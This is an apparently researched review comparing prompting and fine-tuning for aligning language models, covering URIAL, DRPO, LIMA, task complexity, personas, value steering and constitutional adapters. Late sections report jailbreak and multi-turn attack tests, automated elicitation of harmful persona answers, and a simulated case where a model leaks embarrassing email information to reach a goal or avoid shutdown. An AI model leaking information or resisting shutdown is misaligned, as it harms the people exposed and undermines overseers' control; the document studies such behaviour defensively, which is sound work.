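With Mistral 7B v0.2, prompting and SFT scored almost the same on first questions up to 50 examples. After that, SFT kept improving with more examples, but prompting had stopped improving. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored higher from 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result prompting reached with 20 or 30.

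Fine-tuning did much better than prompting on follow-up questions with both models. Adding training examples raised Mistral's score until it nearly matched the official chat version's, while adding examples to the prompt lowered the score. Every SkillMix example has only one turn, so neither method included a follow-up question. The fine-tuned model still applied what it had learned to a longer conversation, but the prompted model seems to have copied the one-turn pattern along with the style.

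Data quality affected both prompting and SFT. When Zhao and colleagues used Evol-Instruct, an older and weaker collection, both methods scored lower at every size they tried.

They also used 25 SkillMix answers to measure how far each method moved the model's predictions. URIAL changed the predictions strongly for the first few tokens of an answer and hardly at all afterwards. SFT on three examples changed them throughout the answer, and SFT on 4,000 changed them more. As in Lin and colleagues' analysis, every model was continuing a supplied answer, so after a good opening the prompted model would be expected to make much the same predictions as the plain base model. The measurement doesn't show which of the later changes improved the answers.

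These results favour the prompt, which needs no training run, for a developer who has a few dozen good examples and whose users ask one question at a time. The model has to process the examples with every request, but if the prompt is fixed, the developer can store and reuse most of that computation. A developer with thousands of examples, or with users who ask follow-up questions, has good reason to fine-tune.

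### Having GPT-4 Turbo write the prompt

URIAL's examples were the work of people. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, automated the writing with a method called DRPO. It repeats three steps:

1. For a given question, GPT-4 Turbo chooses two to five suitable criteria. It can take them from a list of 14, which includes helpfulness, empathy and awareness of the model's own limitations, or add new ones.
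2. GPT-4 Turbo rates an answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion and comments on it.
3. Using the ratings and comments, GPT-4 Turbo writes an improved version.

The reward for an answer is the average rating over the chosen criteria:

reward = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n

If an answer about recent news gets 4 for clarity, 3 for helpfulness and 2 for admitting its limitations, the reward is 3. The comments would point to the low mark, and the next version of the prompt might include a line saying that the model has no access to current news.

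Singla and colleagues first improved 16 example answers in this way, over five rounds each. They then improved each model's system prompt over 20 rounds, trying 120 versions and keeping the best two after each round. When a user asks a question, the program finds the two most similar examples and adds them to the system prompt.

The evaluation used Lin and colleagues' test prompts but left out safety, because nearly every method scored close to the maximum on it. Each chat model received only a basic prompt in the main comparison. The last column shows the results when the chat model also received an optimised prompt.

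| Base model | URIAL | DRPO | Chat version, basic prompt | Chat version, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

According to the paper's summary, base models with DRPO outperform their fine-tuned versions. This is true of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B only when the chat models get a worse prompt, and it is not true of Llama 3 8B, the newest of the three. When both versions have optimised prompts, the chat version wins two comparisons and ties one. The URIAL figure for Llama 3 8B may be a copying error, because all six numbers in that row of the paper are identical to those for Mistral's chat version with URIAL.

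### Was the prompt written for the judge?

The prompt was largely tuned to the judge that scored it. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo guided the search, and the November 2023 version scored the test. Both were given nearly the same instructions, to rate each quality impartially from 1 to 5. The criteria available during the search included all five qualities scored in the test. Singla and colleagues kept the test questions out of the search, which prevented the prompt from adapting to them, but it could still adapt to the kinds of answers GPT-4 Turbo rates highly.

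The optimised prompts suggest what that taste was. Mistral's prompt tells the model to use vivid language, storytelling and warmth and to avoid a robotic tone. Depth and engagement accounted for about two thirds of the prompted base model's lead over Mistral's chat version. Llama 2 70B led its chat version by at most 0.06 points for helpfulness and for clarity, but by 0.28 for factuality.

One control experiment counts against a simple version of this objection. When Singla and colleagues replaced the flexible criteria with a fixed list of the qualities the test scores, the score of Mistral's chat version fell from 4.06 to as low as 3.86, so aiming directly at the scoring criteria was not the best way to score well. But the search still used a near-copy of the final judge, so the experiment can't show that people would prefer the answers as strongly. Votes from people or a judge from another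 developer would be a better test.

Another control experiment supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that examples matter more than instructions. Replacing Mistral's optimised system prompt with a basic one lowered the base model's score only from 4.06 to 4.04. Removing the examples from Llama 2 70B's prompt lowered its score from 4.23 to 3.63.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of chat model explains much of the disagreement. On MT-Bench's first questions, the 70B Llama 2 base model with URIAL scored 7.61, close to the 7.37 of its 2023 chat version. The 70B Llama 3 base model with URIAL scored only 7.71, while its chat version scored 8.96. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt may also suit older base models better because it was developed with them. The best examples they found for Mistral did not reliably help other base models, which fits that explanation.

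The studies also used different tests. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' prompts came from MT-Bench, and their main test had no follow-up questions. In MT-Bench, coding and mathematics make up a quarter of the tasks, and follow-ups count for half of the score. Prompted base models are weak at all three.

Two studies got opposite results with the same prompts. On the five qualities other than safety, Lin and colleagues found that the prompted Mistral base model outscored its chat version by 4.58 to 4.38, and the prompted Llama 2 70B base model outscored its chat version by 4.69 to 4.60. When Singla and colleagues scored the same comparisons, the chat versions led by 3.66 to 3.56 and by 4.07 to 3.97. They used a newer and stricter judge, but they also dropped the developers' recommended system prompts, which may have lowered the chat models' scores in the earlier study. The published figures don't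 show which change reversed the order.

Giving URIAL's prompt to chat models also produced contradictory results. Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered the MT-Bench average of Mistral's v0.2 chat model from 7.55 to 7.21. Singla and colleagues found that it raised the ratings of the chat versions of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, mostly by making their answers more engaging. The two studies tested different models, but a prompt full of greetings and numbered lists probably also helps on a test that scores engagement separately.

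The benefit of the prompt also varied between tests. On Lin and colleagues' prompts, URIAL raised the base models' ratings by more than a point out of 5 in both studies, and left them ahead of their chat versions or no more than 0.3 points behind. On MT-Bench's first questions, it added only about 0.5 points out of 10 for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with using the same models and decoding settings but no examples in the prompt. That still left them 1.1 and 1.3 points behind their chat versions. The gap on follow-up questions is larger and appears with all nine models in the MT-Bench comparison.

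### Newer base models

Direct repeats of these experiments on base models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest is *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), which tested base models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. With more examples, fine-tuning continued to improve and prompting got worse. Fine-tuning needed far more examples to overtake prompting than the 50 that Zhao and colleagues found with Mistral, but the overall pattern is the same.

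Results from one family of base models may not carry over to another. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), Qwen3 base models wrote orderly, informative answers, whereas Llama 3 base models tended to repeat generic definitions or echo the prompt. The paper calls Qwen3 more "alignment-ready". If Qwen3 behaves this way because its pretraining text already contained assistant-style answers, a good result for URIAL on Qwen3 would be weaker evidence for prompting than the same result on Llama 2.

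Developers also now train chat models much further than the versions that URIAL matched in 2023. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their chat versions did, and that the difference increased from one generation of Qwen to the next. The study measured resemblance to people rather than the quality of an assistant's answers, but the growing difference is a reason not to assume that a prompt from 2023 would still bring a base model close to its chat version.

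## What does fine-tuning change that a win rate may miss?

Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. This is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which implies that a base model and its chat version should be about equally capable. Tests since 2023 show that a good deal of ability is present before fine-tuning, but also that fine-tuning makes changes that a judge of single answers would rarely notice.

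### The hypothesis and its first test

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning or preference data.

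The examples varied in topic but shared a style. Four hundred came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, so that the rest would sound like an assistant's.

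Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts and could call a tie. The published figures for four of them count a tie as a full win:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude (April 2023) | 46% |
| Bard, Google's chatbot | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

The fifth was another copy of LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. Workers tended to prefer LIMA to that model too.

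Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the hypothesis. The result against text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI trained that model from a different base model. LLaMA may have been the better starting point, in which case the comparison doesn't show how much RLHF would have added to LLaMA. Only the Alpaca comparison holds the base model fixed, but its datasets differed in quality as well as size. Quality made a difference in a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, where filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

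LIMA's evaluation also measured which answers raters preferred. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models, from the same year, impressed raters but did worse than their base models on factual questions. Raters' preference for LIMA's answers can't rule out a similar gap between appeal and accuracy.

### How long a program does the task need?

Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed meaning. Some critics, including Lambert, take the hypothesis to imply that a model should stop improving after a few examples, and point out that models often keep improving. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that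 score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

C(T, δ | θ) denotes the same quantity when the program can also use a model with weights θ. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch must contain whatever it needs to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If the program can use a pretrained model, a prompt and a few lines of code may be enough. The hypothesis is that, for many tasks people care about, the program must be long without the model but can be short with it.

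Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team built many programs and measured them. This gives an upper limit, since a shorter program may exist. The length includes the code and any data it carries, but not the model or the standard Python libraries. The programs adapted the model in one of three ways:

- A prompt with a few examples, stored in compressed form.
- A set of training examples, also compressed, on which the program fine-tunes the model before using it.
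- A small set of extra weights to add to the model.

The team tested three base models, SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions in ways that can be checked automatically. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

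Prompts were mostly the best method for the shortest programs, fine-tuning on examples for those of medium length, and extra weights for the longest. A prompt therefore achieved the first part of the improvement with a very short program, but the other methods improved the model more. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights for a model with 3 billion parameters.

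The released fine-tuned versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, by contrast, came close to their best scores with programs of about a kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance achievable and that fine-tuning greatly shortens the program needed to achieve it.

But fine-tuning also raised the best score found. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions. Its developers had included training data for both tests in the fine-tuning, which may explain some of the rise. There may also be a better program for the base model that nobody has found.

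These results support the hypothesis as a claim about the amount of information involved, since adapting a model to a task can take kilobytes, while pretraining took terabytes. They don't show that fine-tuning has small effects. An instruction to refuse every request, or to agree with whatever the user believes, fits in a few dozen bytes and would transform how an assistant behaves. The definition also doesn't specify how short the program must be, or how high the score, for the adaptation to count as superficial.

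### Training on answers without questions

If a base model already has the ability to answer, very crude training might bring it out. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models on the answers from the LIMA examples, without the questions.

They compared each result directly with a copy of the same base model trained on questions and answers together. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts:

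| Base model | No training | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo 7B (February 2024) | 4.7% | 43.7% |

On the Elo scale, training on answers alone cut Llama 2's deficit from 644 points to 47. OLMo matters here because its developers had not deliberately put any instruction data into its pretraining text, which people outside Meta cannot confirm for Llama 2.

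Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already linked questions to their answers before fine-tuning. Given a question, the Llama 2 base model assigned the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question 80.4% of the time. The fine-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable than the further questions a base model tends to write, and the model already tends to rank the right answer above other answers.

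Odder methods also had some success. Llama 2 fine-tuned only to write poems won 23.7% of comparisons and could still produce a recipe when asked. The base model won 24.4% when three handwritten rules were applied to its probabilities, without changing its weights. The rules made the response steadily more likely to end, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

The opponent in all these comparisons had about a thousand training examples, so the 43% figure doesn't measure the gap to a full chat model such as Meta's. The untrained models scored 2.4% without in-context examples, so that figure doesn't show what a well-prompted base model would achieve.

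*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) studied how to prompt a base model to write responses resembling those of its aligned version. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count that paper and URIAL as the same kind of support for the hypothesis, since both adapt a model without changing its weights. But measuring resemblance tests only the text of the answers, so a researcher needs questions with an answer key to find out whether the ability behind them is complete.

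### Two tokens and a mathematics test

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's solution and let the model write the rest. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the two tokens were "Alright" and a comma. To find this cue without an answer key, the team listed 20 openings the model was already likely to write, sampled 16 solutions after each one for 30 training problems, and kept the opening after which the final answers agreed with each other most.

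The cue was tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The chat version of the model had a different cue. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off.

| Model and prompt | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, four worked examples | 52.3% | 83.0% |
| Base model, instructions only | 72.2% | 86.6% |
| Chat model, reasoning off | 87.3% | 93.5% |
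| Chat model, reasoning on | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The rise from 52.3% to 83.0% is the most striking result but not the fairest measure of the cue's benefit. The base model scored 20 points lower with the worked examples than with a plain instruction to reason step by step, perhaps because the examples were so brief. Part of the rise came from the cue reversing that loss. With instructions only, the cue raised the score by about 14 points.

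That was still enough for the base model to match a copy that the team had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and to nearly match the chat model with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the chat model scored 10 points higher than the base model's best result.

Much of the remaining gap may be a difference in reliability. In 16 attempts at each problem, the base model with instructions and no cue solved 93.6% of the problems at least once. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making a good start more common. It raised the probability of "Alright" as the first token from 4% to 58%, and after the first two tokens the trained and untrained models mostly predicted the same next tokens.

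Wang and colleagues also traced the source of the cues' effect. The data for a late stage of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining included machine-written reasoning passages, 83% of which began with "Okay". The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. When they made its solutions begin with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. None of the cues they tried helped Llama 3.1 8B much.

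This complicates the hypothesis. A 2026 base model may reason well when prompted because its developers moved material once used in fine-tuning into pretraining. Whether an ability counts as "learned in pretraining" then depends partly on where the developer draws the line between the two stages.

### A better assistant can be a worse imitation of a person

A judge will usually prefer the correct solution to a puzzle over the mistake that most people make. Training a model to match such preferences could therefore make it less like a person. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* tested this with transcripts of psychology experiments covering 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each model read a session and assigned a probability to what the participant did next. A model counted as more human-like if it assigned higher probabilities to the participants'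 real choices.

The base model came out ahead in almost every direct comparison. The average effect size (Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations) was 0.11 against instruction-tuned models and 0.14 against reasoning models, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. The gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and it is widest in experiments on language and on reasoning.

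The chat model's likeliest answer matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. This would not happen if the full explanation were that chat models put nearly all their probability on a single answer while people vary. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality or education made almost no difference to either kind.

Whether fine-tuning causes this loss depends on the behaviour that developers train for. A model called Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in some of the experiments, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than it did before fine-tuning, with an effect size of 0.28.

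### Playing a respondent and estimating a population

The advantage of base models depends on how a researcher asks the question. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, took 59 economics questions from a survey of Americans. In one task, a model answered many times in its own words as if it were a respondent, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the other, the model directly estimated what percentage of people had chosen each option. The base models had prompts suited to them, including an interview format for the first task, so the study directly compares prompted base models with chat models.

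The error below is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options and a model splits 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the distance is 0.30.

| Model | As respondents, base | As respondents, chat | Estimating, base | Estimating, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
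| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

All three base models were better respondents, and two of the three chat models were better estimators. But the base models' error as respondents was about the same as the 0.271 that results from assuming people split evenly over the four options. On a second measure, which gives credit for landing near the right option on an ordered scale, the base models beat that even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

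The chat models did badly as respondents largely because they kept giving the same reply. Their replies were 8 to 14 times as alike as the base models', measured by shared pairs of words, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The chat models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of it.

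### Variety within an answer and between answers

A model's answers to the same question can differ less from one another while each covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* looked at questions on which scientists or the public disagree. A base model asked such a question several times may take a different side each time, which the paper calls distributional pluralism. An aligned model tends to write one longer response that covers many of the useful points from the base model's separate responses. The paper calls this Overton pluralism, after the range of views that a society treats as reasonable.

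A single broad answer is probably better for someone who asks once and wants an overview, and a judge has good reason to prefer it. But a model that writes nearly the same thing 50 times is a poor choice for someone who wants 50 story ideas or a set of simulated interviews. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard collect one answer per prompt, so their win rates reward broad answers but don't measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

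### Why every base model scored zero as an agent

Many people now use models as agents that call software tools over a series of steps. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested one demanding part of this work. In each of 33 tasks, a model receives something from one service, such as a login token or a download link that soon expires, and must use it in time without altering a character. A program checks the result. Each of 38 models made 99 attempts.

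Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 77.8%. All ten models that the paper lists as base models scored 0%. The chat version of Qwen3.5 9B scored 56.6%, while the chat version of the larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 23.2%, so the paper concludes that this ability comes from fine-tuning rather than size.

The zeros do not show what base models can do. The paper's appendix explains that base models have no chat template or format for calling tools, so their text never became a working tool call. They failed before reaching the deadlines and exact copying that the benchmark measures. The system prompt described the task, but the paper mentions no worked examples, and a base model given a question without examples can be marked down for continuing the text instead of answering.

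Several chat models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, also scored 0%, so a zero on this test can have more than one cause. A fair test of prompting would give the base model complete examples of successful tool use, in a format the software can read, and stop its output at the end of each tool call. None of the studies described so far has compared a base model prompted this way with its chat version.

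The benchmark is more informative about what fine-tuning does to a model that already works as an agent. According to the paper, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share one pretrained base and differ only in later training. They scored 70.7%, 48.5% and 74.7% respectively. Of GPT-5.1's 51 failures, 21 came from submitting a wrong value. If the three models do share a base, one fine-tuning update removed a practical skill and a later one restored it. Judges comparing chat answers would have had little chance to notice either change.

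### Refusals and persistent users

Lin and colleagues' 2023 test is still the closest thing to a direct comparison of prompted base models and chat models on plain harmful requests. Their published averages imply a safety rating of about 4.3 out of 5 for the prompted Llama 2 7B base model and about 5.0 for its chat version. For Llama 2 70B, both were close to 5, and prompted Mistral did slightly better than its fine-tuned version. So a good prompt could make some base models of that period as safe as chat models on single requests that made no attempt to get around a refusal.

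However, a base model's refusals are easy to shift. In their study of cues, Wang and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 7B could refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, comply with many harmful requests, or be nearly as selective as Olmo's chat versions, depending on the cue. The base model was able to tell the two kinds of request apart, but it didn't do so reliably.

A small amount of fine-tuning also gave only partial protection. LIMA's training set had 13 examples of refusing all or part of a request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit.

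None of these studies tested how a prompted base model and its chat version each respond to an adversarial user who keeps pushing after a refusal. Safety ratings based on single requests are a poor guide to how the two would compare, since prompted base models already do worse than chat models on ordinary follow-up questions.

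## Can a system prompt replace further fine-tuning of a chat model?

A developer who wants a chat model to take on a particular character, or tailor its advice to a user's values, can write a system prompt or train the model further. The model has already had alignment fine-tuning, so a successful prompt shows only what instructions can add to that training.

In tests of single answers, a system prompt has sometimes matched or beaten a small amount of further fine-tuning. Prompts have done worse in long conversations and when users try to override them.

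### Advice that fits a user's values

In one of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test scenarios, a user can take up a six-month funded residency, but three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on their help. Without information about the user's values, the chat model recommended staying at home. When the prompt stressed achievement and self-direction, two values this user ranks highly, the model recommended the residency.

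The value profiles came from a questionnaire that 959 Americans had answered. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 very different profiles, each covering 19 values, and paired them with 132 scenarios. For each pair, they selected the two values that were relevant to the scenario and mattered most to the user. They then compared three ways of making the answer reflect those values:

- The prompt named and defined the two values. It also listed up to two relevant values that the user cares less about.
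- Activation steering added a fixed vector for each value to the model's internal activations as it wrote.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each value had its own adapter, trained with DPO.

GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The match in the table is the correlation between those ratings and the user's profile, so 1 means both rank the values in the same order and 0 means no relation. A model judge also rated each answer's logic from 1 to 5.

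| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama: logic | Qwen3 8B: match | Qwen: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Relevant values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Steering and relevant values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
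| LoRA and relevant values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

On Llama, the prompt and the adapters did about equally well. On Qwen, the prompt's match was more than twice as high as the adapters'. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped the users by their most important value, the prompt beat the adapters in all 19 groups on Qwen, and combining the two scored highest in every group.

However, each adapter was trained on only about 137 pairs of answers, whereas *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 pairs per value. Qwen's logic rating with the adapters stayed close to its rating without personalisation, which suggests that the adapters hardly changed its answers. More training data might have closed the gap.

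The prompt also listed which relevant values the user cares less about, information the adapters lacked. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that list in a smaller run on Llama, the prompt's match fell from 0.363 to 0.295, below the adapters' 0.377.

People noticed less of a change than the correlations suggest. Fifty-one participants rated how strongly Llama's answers expressed various values on a scale from 1 to 6. The prompt nearly tripled the correlation but raised the average rating for the two target values only from 4.44 to 4.62. People were also more lenient than the model judge about the logic of the combined method's answers. They gave these answers 3.88, compared with 4.10 for answers without personalisation, while the judge gave 3.41 and 3.97.

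### Personas that lead to harmful answers

A legitimate persona can lead a model to a harmful answer. For example, a user might give the model a persona with traditional religious beliefs and ask about same-sex marriage. An answer that argues against it expresses those beliefs, but it may also demean gay people. *When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning can remove the harm while keeping the point of view.

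The researchers collected about 11,000 controversial topics and paired them with personas. GPT-4.1 repeatedly revised the topics and personas to get a harmful answer from GPT-4o mini, which worked for about half of them. A language model then rewrote the harmful answers to respect UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, and the researchers fine-tuned five open chat models on the rewrites. Model judges scored the results from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and for faithfulness to the persona.

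| Model | Harmfulness, persona only | Harmfulness, after SFT | Faithfulness, persona only | Faithfulness, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.789 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.842 | 0.635 |

SFT reduced harmfulness by 36% to 60% but made most models somewhat less faithful. DPO reduced harmfulness further on the Llama and Qwen models but made them less faithful. The remaining harm may be greater than these scores indicate, because in a check on 60 answers, people judged as harmful 24% of the persona-based answers that the model judge had rated safe.

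The study can't show that fine-tuning was necessary. The models without fine-tuning received either the persona alone or no persona. None received the persona with an instruction to respect the UNESCO principles, though a developer would probably try that combination first.

The rewriting step suggests that a system prompt might have helped. The model that rewrote the answers was prompted with the principles, the harmful answer and an explanation of the harm. Its rewrites lowered average harmfulness from 0.66 to 0.30 on debate topics and from 0.72 to 0.25 on news topics. A system prompt might do less well, because rewriting a finished answer is easier than avoiding the harm at the first attempt. However, the fine-tuned models were themselves trained to imitate the output of a prompted model.

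Shen and colleagues also trained versions that accept prompt settings from 1 to 5 for safety and for faithfulness to the persona. The correlations between requested and measured levels were about 0.7 on Gemma 3 12B and below 0.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning teaches these versions what the settings mean, and the prompt then specifies their levels.

### Which values can a prompt change?

A single sentence in the prompt can have a large effect on a chat model's responses. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter chat model continue 1,000 dialogues, with either a plain request for a short response or a request for one that aligned with a named value. A classifier then checked whether the value was present. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards adding or keeping the value, the average score over ten values rose from 0.57 with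 the plain request to 0.83 with the request that named the value.

The classifier was only moderately accurate, and the study included no fine-tuned model. The effect also varied by value, with the score rising from 0.39 to 0.85 for self-direction but only from 0.44 to 0.54 for conformity.

Given this kind of variation, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that developers measure how far each value moves under different methods and, of those that move it far enough, use the one that takes the least work. Flexible values would need only a prompt or an instruction to reason first, and resistant ones would need fine-tuning. If fine-tuning failed, the developer would have to return to pretraining.

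They applied the rule to ten values in each of two small chat models, then checked its 20 recommendations on a separate dataset:

| Recommended method | Cases | Cases in which the check agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 12 |
| Reasoning before answering | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 1 |
| Pretraining | 1 | 1 |

In the other four cases assigned to fine-tuning, a prompt was enough. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases overall, so a developer who ignored the diagnosis and always chose a prompt would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the proposed rule.

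Prompting was also nearly sufficient in the three exceptions. It moved those values by 0.191 to 0.197, while the smallest shift that counted as sufficient was 0.215. The check didn't include any new pretraining, so the one case assigned to pretraining counts as agreement only because none of the methods tested worked. These results support trying a prompt first, but they are weak evidence that researchers can tell in advance which values need fine-tuning.

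Another problem with dividing values this way is that if a developer's prompt can easily change a value, a user's message may be able to change it too. A developer may therefore want to train in the values that are easiest to change by prompting. Zhang and colleagues measured how far answers to survey-style questions moved, which doesn't show how well a change holds up when someone tries to reverse it.

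### A character in the prompt or in the weights

Maiya and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same personas. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona, such as one about a humorous assistant's willingness to tease gently. To train a persona, they first had a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answer questions with these statements in its system prompt. They then used DPO to train a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own, which resembles context distillation. In a second stage, the smaller model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character and was trained on them.

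A judge found the trained version's answers more coherent than the prompted version's 89.2% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 93.4% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 56.5% on Gemma 3 4B. Maiya and colleagues think the prompted Gemma model did better because it exaggerated its personas less. If so, a prompt asking for restraint might have narrowed the gap on the other two models.

GLM 4.5 Air was both the judge and the model whose answers the trained versions had learned to imitate, so it may have favoured their answers for their familiar style. The team also dropped every pair on which the verdict changed when the answers were swapped. Counting those pairs as ties would have brought the win rates closer to 50%.

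The trained personas also held up better on average when users told the models to drop any role-play. Maiya and colleagues tried eight versions of that instruction and used a classifier to identify the persona from each answer. But a model fails this test when it does what the user asked. That standard is right for a safety rule but less clearly right for a sarcastic manner, since a user may have a good reason to want a plain answer.

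Maiya and colleagues tested conversations only up to a second turn. The original model gave an ordinary first answer, and the trained model then had to continue in character. Both stages of training together worked better than the first alone, but the test did not include a system-prompted version for comparison.

### A constitution as a prompt or an adapter

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tests persistence more closely. It starts from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document about values and conduct. One version of the chat model received a summary of the constitution as a system prompt, and another received a prompt about safety. For the trained version, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a small adapter on about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that Claude Opus 5 wrote to illustrate the constitution.

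They trained a second adapter on similar texts about careful work, with no content about values, and subtracted it from the first. The subtraction was meant to remove changes in style and format that any such training would cause. None of the training texts contained a harmful request or a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safeguards).

In the main tests, which used Qwen3.5 4B, the prompts and adapters protected the model about equally well against fixed, single-message jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja then placed increasing amounts of text from old books between the system prompt and the attack. As the filler grew, the prompts protected the model less, and eventually it did worse than it did with the same filler and no prompt. The adapters remained effective at every length tested.

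The adapters also did much better against attackers who worked towards a harmful request over several turns. The constitution adapter raised the rate of successful defence by about 15 percentage points over the unprotected model, and subtracting the control adapter increased the improvement to about 30 points. In separate automated tests for misaligned behaviour, neither prompt had a significant effect.

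The constitution prompt was more useful when the model had simulated email access and could leak embarrassing information to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. It reduced leaks more than the safety prompt did, but the adapters almost eliminated them. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest a prompt may work when it is close to the relevant part of the text.

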